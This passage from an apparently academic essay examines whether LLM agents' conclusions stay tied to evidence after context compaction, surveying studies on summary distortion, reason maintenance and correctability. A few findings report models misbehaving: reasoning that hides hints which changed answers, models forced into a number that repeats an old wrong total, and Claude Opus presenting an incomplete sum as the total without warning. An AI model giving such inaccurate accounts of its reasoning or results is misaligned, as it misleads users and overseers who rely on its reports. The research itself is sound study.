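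A controlled experiment by Liu and Zhao suggests that models treat the presence of individual details as support for a connection between them. They wrote false memories by combining individually plausible details scattered through a history that never connected them. Qwen caught only 8.6 per cent of these when it judged each memory as a whole, and 11.4 per cent when it checked the parts. When the researchers replaced the plausible details with irrelevant passages, acceptance of the false memories fell from 65–88 per cent to 0–10 per cent. A checker might similarly accept "installing driver X started the timeouts" because the record contains both the installation and the timeouts on Tuesday.

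Stricter checking doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers asked for four additional checks that valid memories should have passed, Gemma's admission rate for those memories fell from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent and Llama's from 97.4 to 35.5 per cent. Qwen's rate hardly changed.

Finally, they gave a model a question along with the correct memory, a distorted memory, or no memory. Compared with the correct memory, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the memory raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it. With the surrounding context fixed, changing the memory usually changed a right answer to a wrong one, which is the pattern McCain's definition requires of a basis. The test used cases in which the memory mattered, so these figures don't measure how often bad memories cause trouble in practice.

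### Plans that the summariser adds

Some lines in a summary are not based on any evidence, partly because developers ask summarisers for more than a record of what happened. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. The summariser then has to work out what the agent should do next, and the agent receives this reasoning in the same form as the facts it has established.

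Researchers examined 26,881 summary entries from OpenClaw, an agent system, as it worked on tasks in simulated phone and web applications. A judging model searched the tools' outputs and the previous summary for a source for each entry. It found none for 3.4 per cent of exact identifiers such as names and numbers, 21 per cent of decisions, and 67.7 per cent of open to-do items. These shares are upper bounds because the judge erred on the side of finding no support. The user's original request also didn't count as a source, so an entry that restated it could be counted as unsupported. A to-do item can also lack a source without being false, because it isn't a claim about the world.

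Still, the agents acted on these entries. Min and Chen traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the action carried out a specific line of the summary. The tools' outputs supported only 4 of those 29 lines and contradicted 3. In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summariser recorded the next step as sending the list of movies, and the agent sent every title in the note, including some the friend hadn't asked for. Min and Chen traced only failures, so the count excludes runs in which agents followed an unsupported line and succeeded. Deleting the unsupported lines raised the share of tasks the agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent.

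Most of the unsupported lines in a summary are new, rather than carried over from the previous one. Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions and to-do items, but only about a fifth of these reappeared in the next summary. An agent's record can therefore gain unsupported lines at any compaction, however careful the earlier ones were.

### Hearsay that becomes fact

Claims lose their standing more often when they come from some kinds of text than from others. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) reports that, in the earlier work on factwashing, 55 per cent of memories written from conversational hearsay lost the claim's standing, compared with 7 per cent of those written from business email. Part of the difference may be that business emails contain more plain statements, which have no hedge to drop. The engineer's remark about version 2.3 is closer to hearsay than to a formal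 report, so it is the kind of evidence whose standing summarisers lose more often.

Kwon then tested whether writing notes in a different format would help preserve how certain their claims were. The test used two versions of each of 60 claims, with the same source and degree of certainty. One version gave the source and certainty in parentheses after the claim, and the other put them in labelled fields, such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model compressed each version among the same filler notes. A reader model that wasn't told which version had been used then judged whether the compressed text presented the claim as established, presented it as qualified, or left it out.

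| Compressing model | Labelled fields: standing kept | Parentheses: standing kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |

Both models gained about 15 percentage points from labelled fields. Kwon then publicly committed to a prediction and repeated the test on Haiku with 60 new claims, where the gain was 15.6 points.

These percentages come from extreme conditions. The model had to fit eight notes into 25 words in half of the trials and 12 in the other half, so it often dropped the claim altogether. At 25 words, Haiku stored the claim as plain fact in 28 per cent of cases with parentheses and 11 per cent with fields. At looser limits the effect was small, and Kwon doesn't claim one there. Compaction in ordinary use leaves far more room, so the figures don't predict how often a real summary would drop "not tested". They show that the form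 of a note can affect whether a qualification survives when space is very short.

The reason the fields help is less clear. Labels helped both models, while lengthening the note alone helped neither. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences helped Haiku a good deal but Sonnet hardly at all. Fields also did badly when sources disagreed, because a single source field can't easily hold both "sales said Helsinki" and "the account plan says Berlin".

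Kwon worked alone, writing all the claims and checking a sample of 50 of the reader model's judgements by hand. Both compressing models come from one company. Kwon also lists nine claims withdrawn during the work, including three that were title claims of earlier drafts. An earlier set of ten claims showed no clear effect and suggested a difference between model families that disappeared with the larger set. Kwon deserves credit for publishing these reversals, but they also show how easily such results change with the choice of examples.

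Even if the record preserves how well supported a claim is, the agent may ignore that information. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that agents follow how confidently a stored claim is worded and pay little attention to its source, acting alike on claims with a source, no source, or a forged authority. Tagging a claim as doubtful had no effect, and telling agents to distrust memory only made them stop deciding. The paper recommends keeping the original degree of certainty in the wording when a claim is first recorded, and adding a second source for cases where the agent misses the hedge. If the paper is right about tags, a label such as "CERTAINTY: unverified" could survive every compaction without affecting the agent's conclusions.

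### What repeated compression adds

When each summary draws on the one before it, a detail that one of them drops can return only if the agent reads it again or the model guesses it. To put this exactly, let E be the lost evidence, and m₁ and m₂ the records after the first and second compaction. If the summariser writes m₂ from m₁ without access to E, then

I(E; m₂) ≤ I(E; m₁),

where I measures how much the record reveals about the evidence. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It guarantees that compression can't undo a loss. It doesn't say whether the losses speed up.

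Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, predict that they do. They treat compaction as a rate-distortion problem, which means keeping errors low while storing as few bits as possible. Suppose someone later asks a question Q whose answer is Y, and the record holds B bits, fewer than the answer requires. Then

P(error) ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ N,

where H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits before anyone consults the record, and N is the number of possible answers. If the answer is one of 1,024 equally likely values, the uncertainty is 10 bits. A record that holds only 4 bits will then give a wrong answer at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10, or half, of the time. No cleverness in the summariser or the model can avoid this.

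Summarisers also have to choose what to keep before anyone asks the question. Colaco and Lahjouji measure the extra information this requires by the entropy of the question, but the real amount can be far larger. A record that can answer any of 1,000 unrelated questions with 10-bit answers needs about 10,000 bits, while the entropy of the choice of question is only about 10 bits. A summary that answers "what causes the timeouts?" may therefore be useless for "did anyone test version 2.3?".

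One prediction about repeated summaries is that errors grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary also influences the next. In a test of this prediction, a model with 1.5 billion parameters read a document in pieces, picked up twelve facts on the way, and periodically overwrote its notes with a summary. It recalled between 33 and 56 per cent of the facts and did worst when it summarised most often. When it could search the original text instead, recall stayed near 95 per cent. Overwriting the notes clearly reduced recall, but the results don't show a loss that steadily accelerates, and a test of one very small model on twelve facts is weak evidence about current agents.

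In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 unusual project rules in a simulated conversation of 88 turns and compacted it three times. One rule was "Never use Redis for caching despite its popularity", and another set a retry limit of 7 instead of the default 3. On average over five runs, the model kept 91 per cent of the rules after one compaction, 62 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three. It kept working with the same confidence and broke rules it had lost.

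The rate of loss also didn't rise with every compaction. The second compaction kept 68 per cent of the rules that had survived the first, and the third kept 74 per cent of those that remained. Zahn and Chana use the losses to argue for their own alternative way to store information, so an independent replication would be useful.

Rules like the ban on Redis are instructions, not evidence for a conclusion such as the one about driver X, so their loss doesn't show that an agent loses half its evidence in three compactions. But an agent may well lose evidence in the same way. Each rule departed from what a model would otherwise assume, and once the rule was gone, the model returned to that assumption without noticing. "Not tested" also departs from a usual assumption, because people who call a problem fixed have normally checked. If a summary leaves out those words, the agent has no sign that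 anything is missing.

In another of their tests, they had a model shorten 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000 and then asked it for particular facts. It answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly and reported for the rest that it didn't have the information. (The 40 per cent can hardly apply to all 2,000 facts, since 3,000 characters would leave fewer than four for each of 800 facts.) An agent that has lost a figure, such as the timeout count, can likewise report that it no longer has it when asked. It can't do this for a lost hedge, because "fixed in 2.3" reads as a complete statement.

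Rewriting can also change the claims that survive. Liu and Zhao followed stored memories through repeated rounds of extraction and rewriting, and recorded whether each memory kept the right timing and the right status for its events (planned, uncertain or real). With Gemma as the writer, 15.8 per cent of memories had the wrong status after the first extraction and 78.1 per cent by the fourth round. With Qwen, the share rose from 12 to 92.6 per cent. Timing errors rose almost as much. The researchers treat these figures as descriptive because the set of memories and the writers' settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

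A summary of recent events may influence an agent less than the original text would. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, compared the actions an agent chose with its full history and with three shortened versions of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's choices differed from those it made with the full history by 0.149 when it had the recent events word for word, 0.233 when it had a summary of them, and 0.289 when they were missing. On this measure, the summary preserved only about 40 per cent of the influence of the word-for-word text. Min and colleagues can't say how much of the loss comes from missing content and how much from the model's failure to use what the summary kept.

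### Plausible summaries that change a decision

A summary can be accurate line by line and still lead to a different conclusion from the source. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 300 sections of quarterly company reports, in which managers discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of investor calls. A model condensed each document to about 4 or 5 per cent of its length. Two other models then judged whether the outlook for the company's shares was good, neutral or bad, based on either the full document or the summary.

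The judgement changed for 31.5 per cent of the reports and 24.9 per cent of the calls. Some judgements would be expected to change by chance, so the researchers also had the judging models reread the full documents. Rereading changed the judgement for only 7 per cent of the reports and 5.7 per cent of the calls, so the summaries had a large effect of their own.

Much of the effect on the reports seems to come from missing qualifications. Lee and colleagues divided the documents into single facts and separated the headline results from the caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts that help a reader interpret them. These qualifying facts made up 25 per cent of the reports but only 9 per cent of the summaries. The researchers then added missing facts back to the summaries that had changed a judgement. Adding qualifying facts restored the original judgement in 37 per cent of the reports, compared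 with 16 to 19 per cent for the same number of random or routine facts. The advantage was smaller for the calls, whose summaries had kept more of the context.

Asking the summariser to keep whatever a reader needs to interpret each point reduced the changes for the reports from 31.5 to 21.2 per cent. This is still three times the rate on rereading, but it shows that a summary can cause fewer changes without being longer.

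The judgements also depended on which model wrote the summary. Summaries of the same documents by any two models led to different judgements about a quarter of the time, and some models tended to make the outlook seem better or worse than others did. Two agents could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same report because different models had summarised it. Lee and colleagues studied only large American companies, and they used models as the judges, so human analysts might respond to the same summaries differently.

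### Which distortions break the connection

Omitting evidence from a summary can weaken a conclusion's support or remove its connection to a document. If the summary drops the counts but keeps the claim about driver X that the agent drew from them, the log can still count as part of the basis on the diachronic account, just as the first diner's tip is still based on the bill she has forgotten. But if nothing that came from the engineer's message survives, the message isn't part of the recommendation's basis. On the synchronic account, the basis is whatever remains, so omission usually leaves the agent with less support.

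When compression drops a hedge from a message, the agent's recommendation is still based on evidence on both accounts, even though preservationism no longer applies. For a synchronist, the recommendation is now based on the compressed version, which appears to support it better than the original message did.

The study of financial documents suggests a test of whether a record preserves enough content, which is whether a reader would reach the same decision from it as from the source. About three in ten of the summarised reports failed. The test is sensible for judging whether a summary is fit for use, but it seems too strict for judging whether a conclusion is based on the source, as the second diner's miscalculated tip shows. Changed decisions are therefore better evidence that compression weakens the support for a conclusion than that it stops the conclusion from being based on the source.

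Losing the attribution does more harm on the other accounts. On Evans's theory and on Ye's, it removes the message from the basis of the agent's conclusion. If the summary is a kind of testimony, the agent has lost its best means of judging how far to trust that summary.

On the diachronic account, the link to evidence breaks most clearly when a plan is recorded as a fact. If the agent only intended to try version 2.3 on a spare server, the history behind "tried 2.3 on a spare server" leads back to an intention, not a test result. An intention is at best weak evidence that anyone carried it out. The synchronic account gives the line the same role as a true report of a test, since the agent would rely on both in the same way. This accurately describes how the agent reasons, but it leaves out whether the line came from an actual test, which a user would want to know.

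When a summary states an unsupported cause, the diachronic verdict depends on how the summariser came to link the two facts. If it inferred from the two Tuesday events that the driver was to blame, it reasoned badly from real evidence, and a conclusion that relies on the inference is still based on both events. If it added the "because" only while combining two notes into one sentence, the causal claim resembles the message cut off at a character limit, and it is doubtful that the claim is based on the evidence. Liu and Zhao's audit counts both cases as unsupported, so it can't show which is more common.

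On both the diachronic and the synchronic account, citing only part of the evidence doesn't change what a conclusion is based on, though it does make the agent's stated ground incomplete. The uncited message would be excluded from the basis only on accounts that tie basing to what the agent takes its reasons to be, or to how it would respond to news about them. Partial citation matters more in practice to an engineer who has to decide which of an agent's conclusions to trust. If she discards every claim whose citations don't fully support it, more than half of the discarded claims may have had good evidence in the history.

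## Whether a conclusion still responds to the evidence behind it

Suppose again that the driver X agent learns at step 80 that its log was corrupt. It should withdraw the claim "driver X causes the timeouts", or at least hold it much less firmly. It can keep the claim "fixed in 2.3", which came from the engineer. The recommendation relies on both claims, so the agent should withdraw that too. The agent can't revise its conclusions this selectively if its summary line names no sources.

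### Whether to keep track of justifications

Gilbert Harman held in *Change in View* (1986) that people generally can't remember their justifications for their beliefs and shouldn't try to. Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) describes the two theories Harman was choosing between. On the foundations theory, a person should hold a belief only while she has a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence theory, which Harman preferred, she should keep a belief, however she came by it, as long as it fits with her other beliefs and she has no special reason to doubt it.

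Harman relied partly on debriefing experiments from psychology, in which researchers give people false evidence, wait until they have formed a belief from it, and then reveal that they made the evidence up. Many people keep the belief anyway. Harman concluded that people don't keep track of what evidence supports their beliefs, and so can't tell when new information undermines one. He also argued that the foundations theory would make most beliefs irrational, which he thought absurd. If he is right, someone who keeps her belief after the debriefing may be reasonable. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the more intuitive view that she is unreasonable, and offers a competing explanation of such cases.

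In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) identifies a pattern in which Harman argues that one of two ways to revise beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. This kind of argument has little force for agents, even if it works for people, because a harness can store every document an agent reads, and a link from a claim to its source takes up only a few words of context.

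Doyle had built a program in 1979 that keeps the records Harman thought people should do without. It is called a reason maintenance system, or truth maintenance system. Each reason in it has three parts, written (I, O, c). The program accepts the conclusion c if it accepts everything in the list I and nothing in the list O. The driver X case needs four reasons:

1. Accept "the log is accurate" unless "someone has discredited the log" is accepted.
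2. Accept "driver X causes the timeouts" if "the log is accurate" is accepted.
3. Accept "version 2.3 fixes driver X" unless "a test of version 2.3 failed" is accepted.
4. Accept "upgrade to 2.3" if both "driver X causes the timeouts" and "version 2.3 fixes driver X" are accepted.

When the news about the log arrives, the first reason stops applying. The program drops the claim that the log is accurate, then the claim about the driver, then the recommendation. It keeps the claim about version 2.3. If the agent had a second reason to blame the driver, such as fewer timeouts on a server that uses a different driver, the program would keep the claim about the driver too.

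The program also requires every accepted claim to have a non-circular chain of support. This would matter for an agent that compacts its context repeatedly. After noting that driver X causes the timeouts, the agent might blame the driver for a later failure because of that note, then list the failure in a later summary as evidence against the driver. Doyle's system would stop accepting both claims if the log were withdrawn, but in a summary they would appear to support each other.

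Doyle thinks the dispute with Harman is smaller than it looks. One can imitate Harman's policy in the program by giving each belief a reason that holds unless someone has challenged that belief directly. In the driver X case, news that the log is corrupt challenges the log but not the claim about the driver, so an agent with the same records keeps the claim under Harman's policy and drops it under the other.

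In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies side with Doyle on the main point. They argue that how a person should revise her beliefs depends on her arguments for them, as well as on the beliefs themselves and the logical relations between them. The two agents with identical summaries but different logs are an example, since news that discredits one log affects only one agent's argument.

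Peter Gärdenfors objected that tracking sources takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. His alternative is to rank beliefs by how reluctantly one would give them up. Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never compares the effort the two methods require. When no reason contains an "unless", updating beliefs from their reasons takes time that grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Doyle argues that if the ranking contains all the information in the reasons, updating it should take about as much work.

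Doyle's original program computes what to accept from its recorded reasons, so its conclusions depend on those reasons. A language model has no such mechanism. If its summary reads "driver X causes the timeouts, because of the log", the model may or may not drop the claim when the log turns out to be corrupt. Doyle distinguishes recording reasons from using them, and some of his later systems consult their records only when convenient. To find out whether an agent's conclusion depends on its evidence, one has to change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes.

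### An intervention test

An engineer who controls the harness can do this in four steps.

1. Stop the run just before compaction and save a copy of everything, including the files the agent can open.
2. In some copies, replace the log with one of the same length and layout that points to driver Y. Replace the agent's own remarks about the log too, or the summariser could take the old verdict from them.
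3. In half of the altered copies, let the summariser write a new summary. In the other half, insert a summary from a run with the true log.
4. Let every copy continue to its conclusion, and count how many blame driver X.

Suppose the results were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Log before compaction | Summary after compaction | Runs that blame driver X |
|---|---|---|
| True | Written from the true log | 90 of 100 |
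| Swapped | Written from the swapped log | 20 of 100 |
| Swapped | Old summary, written from the true log | 90 of 100 |

Swapping the log and letting the summary change with it lowers the count from 90 to 20. This drop matters to the diachronic account because it shows that the log influenced the conclusion through the summary, as Swain's definition requires. If the count had stayed at 90, it would have been hard to argue that the conclusion was based on the log's contents.

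On the synchronic account, the relevant comparison is between the two runs with the swapped log. The count is 20 with the new summary and 90 with the old one, so the summary makes a difference while the log stays fixed, which is what McCain's definition requires of a basis.

With the old summary in place, swapping the log doesn't change the count. The screening-off result from the first section predicts this whichever account is right, so the comparison can't decide between them. It is still a useful check on the experiment, because a count of 75 would suggest that information about the log had reached the agent by another route, such as a file or a retained block of reasoning. With 100 runs in each group, though, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of up to about 8 points.

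The counts also limit how many individual conclusions depended on the log. With the true log, 90 of 100 runs blame driver X, and with the swapped log, 80 of 100 don't. If there is a definite fact about what each run would have concluded with the other log, then between 70 and 80 of the 90 runs that blame driver X would not have done so with the swapped log. The other 10 to 20, which the test can't identify, would have blamed it anyway, perhaps because the model had learned in training that the driver is unreliable.

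A change in the conclusion also doesn't prove that the agent used the log as a reason. An alarming word in the new log might have made the model less likely to blame driver X without being evidence about the driver. Two further swaps would help test this. If the agent did use the log as a reason, changing only irrelevant details, such as the dates, should leave the count near 90. Exchanging the drivers' names throughout should then make the agent blame driver Y about as often as it blamed driver X before.

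Other accounts need different interventions. For a dispositional theory such as Evans's, the engineer would leave the log unchanged, tell the agent at step 90 that the log was corrupt, and count how often the agent withdrew its conclusion. For the testimony view, she could keep the wording of the summary but change the name of the model that supposedly wrote it.

### Why the test needs a control with the log in view

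If swapping the log had made no difference even with a rewritten summary, compaction might have broken the connection between the log and the conclusion, or the agent might have ignored the log from the start. To find out which, the engineer needs a control in which the log stays in the context until the agent reaches its conclusion.

Suppose the agent then blames driver X in 92 of 100 runs with the true log and 15 of 100 with the swapped one, a difference of 77. The difference with compaction was 70, so compaction preserved most of the log's influence. If the control counts were 91 and 88 instead, the log would have had almost no influence for compaction to preserve.

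The agent's own explanation can't replace this control. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints such as a suggested answer from the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. These models therefore often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers, even though the hints were still in the context. The exact rates depend on the scoring method, and Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

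Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined the internal states of five small models as they answered yes-or-no questions. On most tasks, they could predict a model's final answer quite accurately from its internal state before it had written any reasoning. They then altered that state to push models towards the wrong answer. The models sometimes invented facts to support that answer, and one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

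An agent could likewise settle on driver X early and write its justification afterwards. It might still have chosen driver X because of what it read in the log. The prediction was also weakest on logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped the models most. So an early decision is more reason to doubt that the conclusion came from the written explanation than to doubt that it came from the evidence. Swapping the log while it is in context is still the way to test whether the conclusion depends on it.

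### Kwon's reclaim evaluation

In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) asks whether a correction can still repair a mistake once a model's memory has shrunk to a short note. In one problem, 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2 cost $46 in total. A planted remark gives the cost of the pens as $27 instead of $18, so the model arrives at $55. It then works through up to eight more turns that reuse the wrong figure.

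Next, a program reduces the conversation to a single note and starts a new session in which the model has only that note. The user says the pens subtotal looks wrong and asks for the corrected total, without supplying it. The reclaim rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the true answer. Every problem has one exact answer, so no judge has to interpret the replies.

Kwon compared four kinds of note:

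- a *lossy* note, which under heavy compression loses the line items but keeps the wrong total
- a *source-first* note, which keeps the line items and drops the total
- a *padded* lossy note, with enough filler to make it at least as long as the source-first one
- a *blank* note, with neither line items nor total

The padded note is there to rule out the possibility that source-first notes work better just because they contain more text. At the heaviest compression, the lossy note for the stationery problem contains only the sentence "You concluded the total before tax was $55." The recovery rates at that setting were:

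| Note | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lossy | 0% | 0% |
| Padded lossy | 0% | 0% |
| Source-first | 99% | 100% |

Kwon acknowledges that the zeros are unsurprising, because nobody can work out the price of the pens from $55. Grok recovered the answer half the time on logic puzzles, where the lossy note happened to keep a usable clue.

Extra information sometimes made recovery less reliable. At the lightest compression, the source-first note contained the line items, the planted subtotal and the wrong total. Llama recovered the true total in 61 per cent of trials with this note, compared with 99 per cent when it had the line items alone. Kwon's explanation is that the old figures lead a weak model to repeat its mistake. Grok recovered the true total every time with either note.

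### Models that decline and models that answer

Kwon tested what models do when they can't recover the answer, giving eight of them either a lossy note or a blank one, followed by the same correction. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined to answer in both cases. The other four gave wrong totals more often with the lossy note than with the blank one: 86 per cent of the time against 3 for DeepSeek, 57 against 0 for Grok, 93 against 54 for Qwen, and 17 against 0 for Llama. All of Grok's wrong answers repeated the old total, but most of DeepSeek's and Qwen's were new mistakes.

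Whether the models declined to answer depended on whether the answer format allowed it. Software often requires a model to put its answer in a fixed field, so Kwon repeated the test on six models with a field that accepted only a number.

| Model | Wrong answers in free text, lossy note | Old wrong total in the required field, lossy note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
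| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

When the note was blank and the same field was required, no model produced the old total. So the required field made the models answer, and the note determined which wrong answer they gave. When the field also accepted "INSUFFICIENT", every model except Llama used that option and gave no wrong totals. Llama's rate of wrong answers rose from 17 to 48 per cent, apparently because it had hedged in free text without giving a figure.

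Kwon found a similar pattern on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests and a program checks the resulting database. Models made the right correction in 6 per cent of trials overall with lossy notes, compared with 76 per cent with source-first notes. When Kwon then required an action but let the models transfer the case to a human, the four strongest models nearly always avoided the wrong exchange, mostly by transferring. When they could not transfer the case, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange 79 per cent of the time and Grok 92 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused to act. These trials reuse only 12 customer cases, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

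### Where keeping the source fails

A source-first note works only if the whole source fits. With longer shopping lists, Llama recovered the total in 88 per cent of trials when the note included every item, and never when one was missing. When an item was missing, Claude Opus 4.8 also failed in all 96 trials, adding up the remaining items and presenting the result as the total without warning. When the note recorded how many of the original items it contained, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials, while Llama did so in only 6.

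Irrelevant material also causes trouble. Kwon mixed four purchased items with others that the customer had considered but not bought. When the program filled the note in list order, eight unbought items were enough to reduce recovery to zero. Counting the items wouldn't have helped, because the note was full of the wrong ones.

Kwon planted an error in the first of several purchases and had the model carry a running total forward in short notes. With lossy notes, about seven of the totals in a chain of eight purchases were wrong. With source-first notes, most of the four-purchase chains recovered, but none of the eight-purchase chains did, because the list of purchases no longer fit in the note.

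A model that writes summaries also has to identify what counts as the source. When a model was told to keep the inputs and wrote the notes itself, recovery was between 49 and 88 per cent, well below the rate for hand-built notes. Notes written by a stronger model allowed 100 per cent recovery on the arithmetic problems. In another test, an ordinary request for a summary allowed recovery in 46 per cent of trials when the summary had plenty of room and in none when it had very little.

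Most of Kwon's problems are artificial, and their answers follow exactly from a few inputs. The cause of a set of timeouts doesn't follow exactly from a log, and a diagnosis may draw on more scattered observations than a short note could hold. Kwon says such cases remain untested and expects keeping the source to help less in them. Most of the mistakes were also planted. In a small test with ten errors that Llama had made itself, it declined to answer every time instead of repeating its old total. On τ-bench, weaker models often took a wrong action even with a blank note, so the finding that a lossy memory is worse than none doesn't extend to every setting.

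### Carrying a belief state instead of the evidence

Some designers of agents take the opposite approach and keep an up-to-date statement of what the agent believes, in place of the material behind it. The theory comes from the study of decisions under uncertainty. A belief state assigns a probability to each way the world might be, given everything the agent has observed:

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t),

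where s_t is the state of the world at step t and h_t is the history up to then. In the standard theory, an agent with the correct b_t needs nothing else from the history to choose its best action. It might seem, then, that such an agent could lose the log without any harm.

That is true only if the belief state covers the reliability of the log as well as the fault in the driver. Suppose the agent starts out 50 per cent confident that driver X is at fault and 90 per cent confident that the log is accurate. An accurate log would point to driver X nine times in ten if the driver is at fault and once in ten if it isn't, while a corrupt log would point to it half the time either way. The log points to driver X. The agent's probabilities should then be:

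| | Driver X at fault | Driver X not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Log accurate | 81% | 9% |
| Log corrupt | 5% | 5% |

The agent should now be 86 per cent confident that the driver is at fault. If it later learns that the log was corrupt, only the bottom row remains, and its confidence should return to 50 per cent. The agent can work this out long after losing the log if it kept all four numbers, but not if it recorded only "driver X at fault, 86 per cent", because it can't tell how much of the 86 per cent came from the log. But the full table quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten sources that might each be accurate or corrupt would require 2,048 entries for this one question.

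Practical designs therefore use words and labels. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PoS, in which the agent acts on a structured record of the objects in its task, their current states and the relations between them. Each state and relation has labels for its source and the agent's confidence in it, plus supporting evidence "when available". The record also lists what the agent still has to find out or do. After every action, the agent proposes an update, and a checker looks for contradictions within the record and between the record and the evidence. PoS also detects when the agent stops making progress and steers it towards a different kind of action.

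Luo and colleagues report that PoS had the best overall score on all four of their benchmarks with each of three language models. Its relative improvement over the strongest rival was up to 22.68 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and up to 37.89 per cent on RCA-100, a set of diagnosis problems. They also found that the checks and the recovery steps contributed to the result.

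These scores measure how well agents complete tasks, and an agent can complete many tasks without having to withdraw a conclusion because its source was bad. The checking component reviews new or changed entries, so an agent that learned a log was corrupt would still have to find and revise the older entries that relied on it. The source labels would make that possible, and a program like Doyle's could do it automatically. But a model may not do it unprompted, since *Manufactured Confidence* found that agents pay little attention to labels on stored claims.

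Kwon's results suggest that an agent can correct a record of this kind only as far as the attached evidence allows. From an entry that reads "total: $55, source: receipt", the agent could identify which document to doubt, but it couldn't work out the right total unless the entry also included the line items. When a conclusion rests on scattered observations with no compact source, labelled beliefs may be the best that an agent can carry forward.

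### Correctability and basing

A conclusion can be based on a source and still be impossible to correct, so Kwon's results don't show that a conclusion stops being based on its source once the source is gone. The model reached $55 by adding $28 for the notebooks to the planted $27. After compaction, the agent has no means of correcting that total, but the total still came from the receipt. On the diachronic account, it is therefore still based on those figures, much as the first diner's tip is still based on her bill.

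Conversely, a high recovery rate doesn't show that the original conclusion was based on the source. The source-first note at heavy compression doesn't contain the $55. When the model answers $46, it draws a new conclusion from line items in its context, and it could do the same if its earlier total had been a guess.

The comparison between lossy and blank notes bears more directly on basing. Kwon kept the question, the correction and the required field the same and changed only the note. The old total appeared in 49 to 100 per cent of answers with the lossy note and in none with the blank one. Since the note is the surviving record, this supports the synchronic claim that the record is a basis for the conclusion. It does not support the further claim that the record is the *only* basis, because Kwon did not test what happens when the original receipt changes and the note changes with it.

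The models that declined are harder to interpret. On a dispositional theory, giving up $55 after hearing that the pens subtotal is wrong would suggest that the total had been based on that subtotal. But every model in this comparison received the correction, so we can't tell how many would have stood by $55 without it. A model that never states a total it can't check would have declined either way, so its declining wouldn't be a response to the correction.

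None of the studies discussed so far runs the most direct test of basing. In that experiment, researchers would swap the evidence before an ordinary compaction, once with a rewritten summary and once with the old one, and include a control in which the evidence stays in view. They would also tell the agent, late in the run, that the evidence was bad. If the evidence is a log, the agent might reach a different conclusion when it is given a different log from the start, with or without compaction, but keep its conclusion when it learns at step 80 that the log was corrupt. Such a conclusion would have come from the log but would no longer respond to new information about it. A diachronic theorist would call it based on the log, and Evans would not. Agents whose summaries keep claims without their sources seem likely to behave this way.

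## Whether evidence that can be fetched back still counts as held

When the driver X agent recommends version 2.3 at step 90, the log it read at step 5 may still be on a disk, where the agent could retrieve it with one command. It is unclear whether the agent *has* the log as evidence or merely could get it. This matters because several accounts of basing say that a person can base a belief only on reasons they still have. If a log on a disk is such a reason, the agent loses less than it seemed to when the log is evicted from its context.

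### What it takes to have evidence

According to Perrine's *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (2018), Richard Feldman treats everything stored in a person's mind as her possible evidence, but says that only what she is currently thinking of is available to her. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of what a person is thinking of is the text in its context. On this view, the log stopped being the agent's evidence when the harness removed it at step 40.

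Perrine objects that people would then lose most of their knowledge whenever they slept or thought about something else. But it seems too generous to count everything stored in a person's mind as evidence she has. McCain, following Feldman, imagines Sara, who has a deeply buried memory that it rained on a certain day when she was three. She could recall it only after years of training and therapy. McCain thinks this memory isn't evidence she has now. He proposes that a person has something as evidence on a question if she is aware of it or disposed to bring it to mind when she considers that question.

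On McCain's proposal, an agent has the log as evidence only if it would open the log when considering what causes the timeouts. Two agents with the same file and the same command for opening it could therefore have different evidence.

Perrine thinks that this ties evidence too closely to a person's habits. In one example, a scholar called Ray has published sound studies that support one of his beliefs. He remembers them and could summarise them on request, but when he considers the matter himself, he thinks only of his prejudices. The studies still seem to be part of his evidence. Perrine also gives a counterexample to the weaker requirement that a person be *able* to recall the evidence by reflecting. Hal's attention span is too short for him to reflect on whether his beliefs are true. Yet if someone asks where his sister lives, he remembers visiting her in Nashville, and those memories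 seem to be part of his evidence even while he is thinking about something else.

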